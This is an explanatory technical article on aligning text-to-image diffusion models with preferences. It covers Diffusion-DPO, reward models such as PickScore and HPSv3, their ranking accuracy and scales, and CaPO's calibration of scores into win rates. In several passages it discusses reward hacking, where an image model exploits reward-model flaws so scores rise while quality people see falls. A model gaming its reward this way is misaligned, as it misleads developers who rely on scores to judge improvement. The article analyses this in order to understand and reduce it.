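# Reward calibration and preference pair selection for aligning diffusion models

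## How image models are trained on preferences

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Large models usually go through pre-training on a huge dataset, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference alignment, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes this sequence as the standard pipeline. Preference alignment trains the model on pairs of images for the same prompt, with one image marked as better. At first people marked the better image, but increasingly a reward model does. A reward model is a second network that scores an image, usually given its prompt, as a substitute for human judgment.

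Reward calibration turns such scores into numbers that mean the same thing across prompts or reward models. Preference pair selection means choosing which two images to train on when a prompt has many candidates. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for both, Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*.

Preference training addresses a gap left by pre-training, which fits a model to its training data rather than to what viewers want. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that a model can learn to produce technically plausible pictures and still miss an artistic nuance or half of a complicated prompt.

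### From noise to an image

Training a diffusion model begins by spoiling good images. Take an image $x$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The time $t$ sets the mixture. Near the start $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is almost clean; near the end $\sigma_t$ is close to 1 and almost nothing of the image survives. The network sees the noisy mixture, the time and the prompt $c$, and has to guess the noise that went in. Its guess is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The noise-prediction error, or denoising error, is the squared distance between the guess and the truth:

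$$e_\theta(x_t) = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) made this recipe work well for images, though without prompts. Each training step picks an image and one of 1,000 noise levels at random, adds that much noise, and adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error. To generate an image, the model runs the process backwards from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, it subtracts a scaled version of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

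A guess at the noise also gives a guess at the clean image, $(x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, because the mixture and the noise together determine the image. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimizing the error in the noise guess also minimizes the error in the image guess. At any given noise level, the two errors differ only by a fixed factor.

A convenient label for the noise level is the log signal-to-noise ratio, or log-SNR:

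$$\lambda_t = \log(\alpha_t^2 / \sigma_t^2)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, signal and noise are equally strong. On the common schedule where $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, a log-SNR of 4 means that $\alpha_t^2$ is about 0.98, so the network only has to remove a little noise. At a log-SNR of −4, $\alpha_t^2$ is about 0.02, and the network has to predict the image from the prompt and a faint trace of signal. Generation moves from low log-SNR to high, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as coarse structure first, fine detail later.

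Log-SNR also provides the link between denoising and probability that preference training depends on. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the usual diffusion training losses all sum denoising errors over log-SNR and differ only in how they weight the noise levels. If every level of log-SNR gets equal weight, the sum equals, up to a constant, a bound on how improbable the model makes the image. So a low denoising error on an image can serve as an imperfect proxy for a high probability of producing it. Equal weighting is not the best choice for picture quality, however. On a standard set of small images, Ho and colleagues got an FID score (a distance from real images, lower being better) of 13.51 with the weights from the probability bound and 3.17 with simpler ones.

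Modern systems refine this method without changing the structure of the loss. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) denoises a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 medium (SD3-M) does too, but it predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise, which changes how much each noise level counts in the loss.

### From scores to preferences

A reward model takes an image and a prompt and returns one number, $r(x, c)$. To connect numbers with choices, most work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference in their scores:

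$$P(x \succ x' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x,c) - r(x',c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $\sigma$ without a subscript is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, not the noise strength $\sigma_t$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further point raises the probability by less.

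Developers train a reward model on pairs of images from which people have already chosen the one they prefer. They adjust the model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x^+,c) - r(x^-,c))$, where $x^+$ is the winner and $x^-$ the loser. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point lower.

This procedure does not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every image for one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a well-known under-specification of the model. It does not affect methods that only compare two images for the same prompt, but it means that a score of 11 does not by itself show that an image is good.

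### Reward minus drift

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the image model to score as high as possible. The standard objective adds a brake:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x|c)$ is the probability that the model in training produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training began. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference. It is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over images that the trained model makes, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

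Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a model as it moves away from the original model. First, a reward model is accurate only on the kind of output it was trained on, so a model that moves too far will produce outputs that are scored wrongly. This can lead to a form of reward hacking, in which reward scores rise while the quality people see falls. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring answer every time.

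Early methods optimized this kind of objective with reinforcement learning or by sending gradients from the reward model back through the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning gives noisy, unstable updates at scale, and that the gradient method uses a lot of memory and can over-optimize the reward.

### How DPO removes the explicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses some algebra to avoid the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues developed it for language models, but the argument holds whether $x$ is a paragraph or a picture.

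It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

A reward gap of 1 between two images multiplies their relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ only weakly restrains the effect of the reward. The constant $Z(c)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is impractical to compute because it requires a sum over every possible image.

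So turn the equation round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The constant is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for human preference that contains two image models and no reward model. Replace the ideal $p^*$ with the model in training, fit it to the observed choices, and the result is the DPO loss:

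$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^-|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-|c)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta \log (p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. That quantity, called the implicit reward, measures how much more likely an image is under the trained model than under the reference model. Training raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a sigmoid weight that increases as the implicit rewards favor the loser more. The weight is about 0.05 if they favor the winner by 3 and about 0.95 if they favor the loser by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when trained without this weighting.

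DPO removes the reward model from the training loop, but a person or a model still has to choose the preferred image in each pair.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

The DPO loss is easy to compute for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each word it generates. A diffusion model's probability for an image can't be computed directly, because it is the total over the countless denoising paths that can end in that image. Lai and colleagues explain that working with the paths themselves is no better, because the calculation needs paths that end at one particular image, while the sampler runs forward without that constraint. The calculation also requires tracking hundreds or thousands of steps for two images under two models.

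In 2023 Bram Wallace and colleagues developed a usable approximation, Diffusion-DPO, which applies the reward and the drift penalty to whole paths instead of finished images. The DPO algebra still works, and because a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, its logarithm is a sum with one term per step.

The true paths are unavailable, so Wallace and colleagues, as Liu and colleagues recount, used the forward process instead, adding noise to the finished image as in ordinary training. The supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* arrives at the same result by defining an image's reward as the average reward of its noised paths. Along these paths, the log-probability ratio can be computed as the reference model's denoising error minus the trained model's, weighted and averaged over noise levels. For a diffusion model,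 the implicit reward of an image is therefore how much better the trained model denoises it than the reference model does.

One obstacle is left. The average over noise levels sits inside the log-sigmoid, so a single training step would have to visit all of them. Jensen's inequality, which relates a convex function of an average to the average of the function, allows the average to move outside. The price is that the new loss is an upper bound on the old one. Each step then needs one random noise level per pair. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the outcome in a form equivalent to this:

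$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega(\lambda_t)\big[\,(e_\theta(x_t^+) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^+)) - (e_\theta(x_t^-) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^-))\,\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight on the noise level, typically a constant. The average is over pairs, noise levels and draws of noise.

The four errors have different jobs:

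- $e_\theta(x_t^+)$ is the trained model's error on the winner. Lowering it lowers the loss, so the model learns to denoise the winner better and becomes more likely to produce images like it.
- $e_\theta(x_t^-)$ is the trained model's error on the loser. It enters with the opposite sign, so the model learns to denoise the loser worse.
- $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^+)$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^-)$ come from the frozen model and never change for a given noisy image. They set the baseline, so an image that is easy to denoise for everyone earns no credit for being easy.

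At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the error on the winner then falls from 0.1000 to 0.0995 and the error on the loser rises from 0.1000 to 0.1005. The bracket is now −0.001. If the multiplier in front of it is 2,000, the sigmoid's input is 2, its output is 0.88, and the loss drops to 0.13. Multipliers of this size are normal. According to the same supplement, Lee and colleagues tried $\beta$ values from 2,000 to 4,000 when they trained SDXL with DPO.

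This also shows how $\beta$ limits drift. When $\beta$ is large, a tiny change in the errors is enough to make the loss small, so the gradient fades and the model stays near where it began. A smaller $\beta$ means the model has to move much further to lower the loss by the same amount.

Suppose instead that the error on the winner *rises* by 0.0005 and the error on the loser rises by 0.0015. The bracket is again −0.001 and the loss is the same as before, but the model is now worse at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so a falling loss is not by itself evidence that the model has got better at denoising the images people prefer.

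Papers on the method differ in the loss they present and in how they add noise. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a surrogate that drops the log-sigmoid and minimizes the weighted difference. This conveys the direction of the update well enough, but the gradient no longer fades, so there is no point at which the model has pushed the loser far enough away. The original Diffusion-DPO added the same noise to both images, while Lee and colleagues drew it separately for each and found slightly better results.

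### Pick-a-Pic and the first results

Wallace and colleagues needed a large supply of human choices, which they got from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Kirstain's team built a web application where anyone could type a prompt and receive two images. The user picked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The team also piloted showing four images at a time, and two images without the option of a tie. Two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept people more engaged.

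The first version, used in the paper's experiments, had 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. The second version, which is still in use, has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the first version's user identifiers to fit separate preferences for 631 people.

Kirstain and colleagues valued the data because the people judging the images were the same people who had wanted them. They used it to train a reward model, PickScore, which matched users' choices 70.5% of the time on unseen prompts. Human experts scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8% rather than 50% because ties earn partial credit. The experts did not know what the user had in mind, so PickScore's lead over them is less impressive than it sounds. The results also show that much of a preference can't be inferred from the prompt and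 the two images, and the labels are noisy as well.

Training on Pick-a-Pic also departs from the DPO theory, in which the pairs come from the reference model itself. The dataset's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and variants of SDXL, at various settings, so a model that trains on them learns partly from images it would not have made.

Diffusion-DPO still improved SDXL's scores on three reward models. Lee and colleagues compared the original SDXL with the version Wallace and colleagues had trained on Pick-a-Pic, using the same standard set of test prompts for both. The average score rose from 11.30 to 11.59 on MPS, which measures overall human preference; from 0.826 to 0.834 on VQAscore, which measures how well the image fits the prompt; and from 5.953 to 6.049 on VILA, which rates aesthetics. These scores come from reward models, not people. Liu and colleagues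 note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models. Yang and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic takes thousands of GPU hours, in addition to the work of collecting the labels.

Replacing human judges with reward models removes both the labeling cost and the mismatch, since the base model can generate its own candidates for a reward model to score. But the scores are hard to interpret because each reward model has its own scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the three improvements above (0.29 in MPS, 0.096 in VILA and 0.008 in VQAscore) become preferences of 57%, 52% and 50.2%. These percentages reflect the units of each scale more than the images themselves. Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem by using only the order of the two images. CaPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a regression loss that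 also uses the size of the gap between their scores, so it needs a scale on which that size is meaningful.

The other question is which two images to compare. Pick-a-Pic users saw two images at a time, so the images already came in pairs. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. When several reward models score the images, the best image on one score may be among the worst on another.

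## Choosing reward models and reading their scores

Reward models can rate the same image differently because they measure different qualities. Some predict how much people will like the image overall, others measure how well it matches the prompt, and a few measure only how attractive it is. They also compute their scores in different ways.

### How the common models make a score

Many reward models start from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. PickScore is a CLIP model trained further on the Pick-a-Pic choices. Its score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which grows as they point in more similar directions. HPSv2 is also a CLIP model trained on human choices, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong,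 Kao and colleagues, 2026). MPS, which CaPO uses for overall preference, also multiplies in the embedding of a short text that describes what to judge, such as aesthetic quality, according to the supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*.

VQAscore measures how well an image fits its prompt. It gives the image to a model that answers questions about pictures and asks whether the figure shows what the prompt describes, yes or no. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes", so it always lies between 0 and 1. VILA rates aesthetics from 1 to 10 and ignores the prompt, so a beautiful image of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a dog or a cat.

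*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025), the successor to HPSv2, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), and trained it on 1.5 million pairs. The dataset added images from newer generators and high-quality photographs, which earlier preference datasets lacked. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair that the team had annotated, and their average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the data behind HPSv2.

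### What developers use in late 2026

Developers still train with PickScore, a reward model from 2023. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard based on blind votes between images, used it in October 2026 alongside its own new reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the new model, which was built from a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

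Training the reward model on more votes made it more useful for training an image model. Ban and colleagues trained the same image model with successive versions of Arena's reward model and compared each result with the original. The trained model won 53.7% of the comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. But the judge was another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and which reward model comes out ahead depends on the judge. Training with PickScore instead gave a win rate of 58.1% with Gemini as judge, below Arena's 64.2%, but 61.1% with GPT-5.4 as judge, above Arena's 56.1%. So it isn't clear that Arena's much larger model is the better one to train with.

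Other recent reward models write out their reasoning before they score. RubricRM, from Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), takes a prompt and two images and writes a list of weighted criteria for that prompt. It then gives each image 0 to 4 points on every criterion and adds up the weighted points. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that, on image generation and editing benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model beat every open model that outputs only a number.

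A judge that compares two images at a time is inefficient for pair selection, because comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 calls, while PickScore needs only 16 scores. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that many image reward models learn from pairs but then score single images. CaPO uses such models to score images individually.

### How often they agree with people

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the image people chose. The first two columns below come from Ma and colleagues, and the other three from Kan and colleagues. MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench are benchmarks of human choices between generated images. Random guessing gives about 50%, or somewhat more where ties count.

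| Model | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 (HPSv3's own test set) | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 63.1% | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 63.8% | 65.3% | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 65.6% | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| RubricRM (9 billion parameters) | – | – | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

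Reward models do best on data similar to what they were trained on. PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost 7 points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it, 79.8% to 83.3%, on the test set made for HPSv2. HPSv3 drops from 76.9% on its own test set to 60.2% on MMRB2. The general-purpose model that RubricRM started from scores about 66% on MMRB2 without RubricRM's training. MMRB2 has only 1,000 image-generation pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and Gemini's small lead over RubricRM may be due to chance.

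The labels also contain mistakes. Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. Every model in the table scored 9 to 11 points higher on these pairs, so a good part of the apparent error on the full benchmark comes from disputed or mislabeled pairs.

Average accuracy can also hide a specific weakness. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which one image had visible defects, such as distorted objects or extra limbs, and the other did not. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of them. ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, reached 68% when ties counted as half. A third model, UnifiedReward, was right on 86 pairs and wrong on 24, but it gave both images the same score in the other 92, which leaves no basis for choosing a winner.

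Reward models are also weak at counting and spatial position. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired each image with a right and a wrong description. On a test of object position, PickScore was correct 50.6% of the time, HPSv2 50.0% and HPSv3 85.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, reached 97.0%. Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes visual reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's base model, while Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL. However, Su and colleagues saw the same erosion when they trained a smaller model.

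### Two models with 88% accuracy

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists much higher accuracies: 60.30% for CLIP, 72.88% for HPS, 87.58% for ICT and 88.47% for HP. It uses these numbers to divide the four reward models into weak and strong, and training runs longest with the strong ones.

Six of its eight authors had also built ICT, HP and Pick-High, one of the two test sets, which were introduced in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). ICT scores how fully an image contains what the text describes, and is designed not to penalize extra detail. HP scores the image alone. Pick-High adds a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic. To make it, the team had language models elaborate the original prompt and gave the result to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer generator than those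 behind Pick-a-Pic. They ranked the new image above both old ones by rule, without a human vote on each comparison.

ICT and HP scored 100% on every comparison that involved one of these new images. They had trained on images made in the same way, and a model could get a perfect score just by recognizing the newer generator. On the pairs that people had judged, ICT scored 64.65% and HP 64.97%, compared with 64.29% for CLIP, 66.98% for HPSv2 and 74.80% for PickScore, although PickScore had the advantage of being tested on the dataset it was trained on. The division into strong and weak models therefore comes from the comparisons whose winners the test's designers decided in advance.

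Some separate evidence supports using HP as a training reward. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, and 61.7% of the time they preferred those from a model trained with HP to those from one trained with PickScore. But this doesn't make 88% a reliable estimate of how often HP agrees with people.

### Perfect rankings with meaningless gaps

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Suppose people compare three images for one prompt, and choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 82% of the time. Here are three imaginary reward models, with the preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula derives from their scores:

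| | Scores of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Model 1 | 1.5, 1.1, 0 | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Model 2 | 0.015, 0.011, 0 | 50.1% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| Model 3 | 9, 1, 0 | over 99.9% | 73% | over 99.9% |

All three models rank the images perfectly, but only Model 1 gets the percentages right. Multiplying Model 2's scores by 100 would correct its percentages, but no multiplier would correct Model 3's, because it puts a huge gap between A and B, the pair on which people are most divided. A training method that uses the size of the gap would therefore train most strongly on the pair with the weakest human preference.

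Model 1 has statistical calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To test a real reward model for this, collect all the pairs for which it gives a preference of about 70% and count how often people chose the favored image. The answer should be about 70%, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is not enough, since a model that gave 50% for every pair could pass this test and still be useless for choosing winners. (The "calibrated" in CaPO's name refers to something else, the conversion of scores into win rates.)

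Comparability is a separate property, which means that a score or a gap between scores has the same meaning on another reward model or another prompt. Raw scores are not comparable across reward models. In the 2026 paper by Ba and colleagues, images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, average 22.7 on PickScore, 0.34 on CLIP and 0.29 on HPS.

The spreads differ even more than the averages. The same paper scored 50 images for a single prompt early in training, before human experts saw any reward hacking. The standard deviation was 0.124 on ICT and 0.0011 on HP. Simply adding the two scores would let ICT determine almost every comparison. Putting HP's typical gap of 0.0011 into the Bradley-Terry formula would give a preference of 50.03%. HP's gaps were never meant as probabilities, because its training used a different loss, which only requires the better image to lead by a set margin.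 Ban and colleagues rescale each reward separately before combining them, so that none dominates because of its scale.

### Training a reward model's confidence

HPSv3 has a way to express doubt. For each image it outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and treats the score as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The probability of preferring one image to another is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the possible draws:

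$$P(x \succ x' \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r - r')\big], \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, s^2), \quad r' \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu', s'^2)$$

A larger spread moves the predicted preference probability toward 50%. If the means are 2 points apart, the probability is 88% with no spread and about 73% with a standard deviation of 2 on each score. During training, the model can therefore reduce its loss on confusing pairs by widening the spread without moving the means.

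Ma and colleagues compared this with the ordinary loss on the same network. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic and by less than 1 point on each of three other test sets. Accuracy measures ranking, so these results don't show whether people prefer an image 73% of the time when HPSv3 predicts a 73% preference for it. The training data gives some reason to doubt it. Of the pairs its annotators labeled, the team used only those with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%, and a model that sees few close calls has little opportunity to learn when to predict a 60% preference.

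Su and colleagues tried another approach, which they call calibrating the model's uncertainty. They asked a vision-language model whether an image was a good image of the prompt, used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and trained that probability on human preference pairs. The model kept most of its visual reasoning, but its preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with a separate scoring layer.

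The loss also limits how confident the model can be. It puts the difference between two "Yes" probabilities into the sigmoid, and that difference can't exceed 1, so the largest preference the formula can produce is 73%, even for a pair on which everyone agrees. The resulting preferences therefore can't match human frequencies across the whole range, even if training improves the "Yes" probabilities themselves.

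### The same score on different prompts

Preference training does not determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, which makes the test by Su and colleagues hard to interpret. The test compares one image's scores under two different prompts, so PickScore and HPSv2 could have performed near chance because of arbitrary differences in level between prompts, poor image understanding, or both.

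Su and colleagues propose to address both problems by mixing ordinary preference pairs with pairs that share an image and have one correct and one incorrect description. The second kind makes up about 24% of their 157,209 pairs. The resulting model chose the preferred image 66.3% of the time on ImageReward's test set, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and did much better than HPSv3 on the visual reasoning tests.

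Differences in score level also make averages hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues report that images from the generator Flux-dev average 11.70 on HPSv3 for prompts about characters and 9.39 for prompts about design. These scores alone can't show whether Flux-dev is better at characters or HPSv3 scores that subject higher in general.

The highest achievable score also varies by prompt. The 2026 paper by Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and scored them with ICT. Both the range of scores and the top score differed between prompts, and the paper's plots for HP show the same pattern. Each top score is the best of 50 attempts by one image model, so a better model or more attempts might score higher. The limit still matters in practice because a training method has to work with the images its model can make.

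The paper later reports average CLIP scores of 0.14, 0.22 and 0.30 for three prompts, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 or 0.04 within each prompt, so an excellent score on one prompt would be a terrible one on another. Reward hacking had already begun when these scores were measured, so the exact numbers may not hold for a model without it.

The paper argues that a single target score for every prompt causes reward hacking, because on some prompts the diffusion model can reach the target only by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Its optimal-transport method instead sets separate targets for each prompt. A fixed cutoff causes a similar problem in pair selection. If a developer accepted only winners with a CLIP score above 0.25, most of the training pairs would come from prompts that score high anyway, and some prompts might supply none.

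## Converting raw scores into win rates

CaPO replaces each image's raw score with a calibrated reward to give the scores a common point of comparison. The calibrated reward estimates how often an image would win against the other images that the base model makes for the same prompt.

### From score gaps to win rates

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* starts by defining the win rate of an image over the whole reference model:

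$$P(x \succ p_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)}\big[P(x \succ x' \mid c)\big]$$

This is the chance that $x$ beats an image drawn at random from the reference model. Computing it exactly would take endless images, so Lee and colleagues generate $N$ of them and compare each with the other $N-1$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each score gap into a win probability, and the average of these is the calibrated reward:

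$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x_i, c) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(r(x_i,c) - r(x_j,c)\big)$$

Here is the whole calculation for four images with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Image (score) | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2) | – | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.855 |
| B (1) | 0.269 | – | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.627 |
| C (0) | 0.119 | 0.269 | – | 0.731 | 0.373 |
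| D (−1) | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | – | 0.145 |

If A had scored 12 instead of 2, its calibrated reward would rise only from 0.855 to almost 1, because it was already winning most of its comparisons. Calibration therefore limits the influence of outlier scores, which matters if a flaw in the reward model produces them.

Under this definition, the average calibrated reward of the trained model's images is the reward model's estimate of their win rate, the chance that one of them beats an image from the base model. This win rate is 50% before training, when the two models are identical, and training aims to raise it.

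The estimate is rough when $N$ is small. Lee and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 images per prompt and chose 16 as a good trade-off between compute and improvement. Since every win probability lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of an image's calibrated reward can't exceed 0.19 with 8 images, 0.13 with 16 or 0.09 with 32. The real error is usually smaller, because few comparisons are certain wins or losses.

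### A different rule for VQAscore

VQAscore is the probability of a "Yes" answer, so its gaps were never meant for the Bradley-Terry formula. The supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* uses a ratio instead:

$$P(x \succ x' \mid c) = \frac{s^\tau}{s^\tau + s'^\tau}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two VQAscores, and $\tau$ is a temperature that Lee and colleagues left at 1. At that temperature, an image scoring 0.95 has a 61% chance of beating one scoring 0.60, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61. The averaging step is the same as before. Four images with VQAscores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 get calibrated rewards of 0.551, 0.534, 0.515 and 0.400.

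(The ratio rule is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the logarithm of the score, with $\tau$ as a multiplier. So 0.02 against 0.01 counts as much as 1.0 against 0.5, although both images in the first pair almost certainly fail to match the prompt.)

VILA's aesthetic score goes directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, even though VILA was not trained with that formula. This assumes that an image scoring one point higher than another would be preferred 73% of the time.

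### A shared range is not a shared scale

All these calibrated rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't equally spread out. The four preference scores range from 0.145 to 0.855, a span of 0.71. The four VQAscores range from 0.400 to 0.551, a span of 0.15, even though the worst of those images had a much lower raw score than the others.

When CaPO uses several rewards, it takes the plain average of an image's calibrated rewards. Suppose that the two sets of scores belong to the same four images and disagree completely, so that A has the best preference score and the worst VQAscore:

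| Image | Preference score | VQAscore | Average of raw scores | Average of calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.628 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.571 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.453 |
| D | −1 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.348 |

Both averages rank the images in the same order as the preference score. Calibration has reduced its advantage, but the preference score's range is still almost five times that of VQAscore, and VQAscore can't change the ranking.

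The temperature could change that. With $\tau = 5$, the same four VQAscores would give calibrated rewards from 0.12 to 0.70, nearly as wide a span as the preference score's. So both $\tau$ and the choice to count one VILA point as one Bradley-Terry point implicitly affect how much prompt fidelity counts. Lee and colleagues report that $\tau = 1$ worked well in their experiments, but a developer who adds a new reward model has to choose $\tau$ again.

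### Calibration keeps the order

Within one prompt, calibration never changes which of two images has the higher score. To see why, suppose image $i$ outscores image $j$. Against any third image $k$, image $i$ has the better chance, because the sigmoid always increases:

$$\sigma(r_i - r_k) > \sigma(r_j - r_k)$$

The only other comparison is between $i$ and $j$ themselves, where $i$ has more than a 50% chance of winning and $j$ has less. Every term in $i$'s average is therefore larger than the matching term in $j$'s, so $i$ has the higher calibrated reward. The same argument applies to the ratio rule, since $s/(s+s')$ rises with $s$ and falls with $s'$.

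Calibration doesn't change how each reward model ranks the images for a prompt. A developer who uses one reward model and picks the best and worst of 16 images will therefore pick the same two with or without calibration. Diffusion-DPO uses only the order of a pair, so it would train on the same data. Pareto dominance compares images on one reward at a time, so the upper and lower frontiers don't change either.

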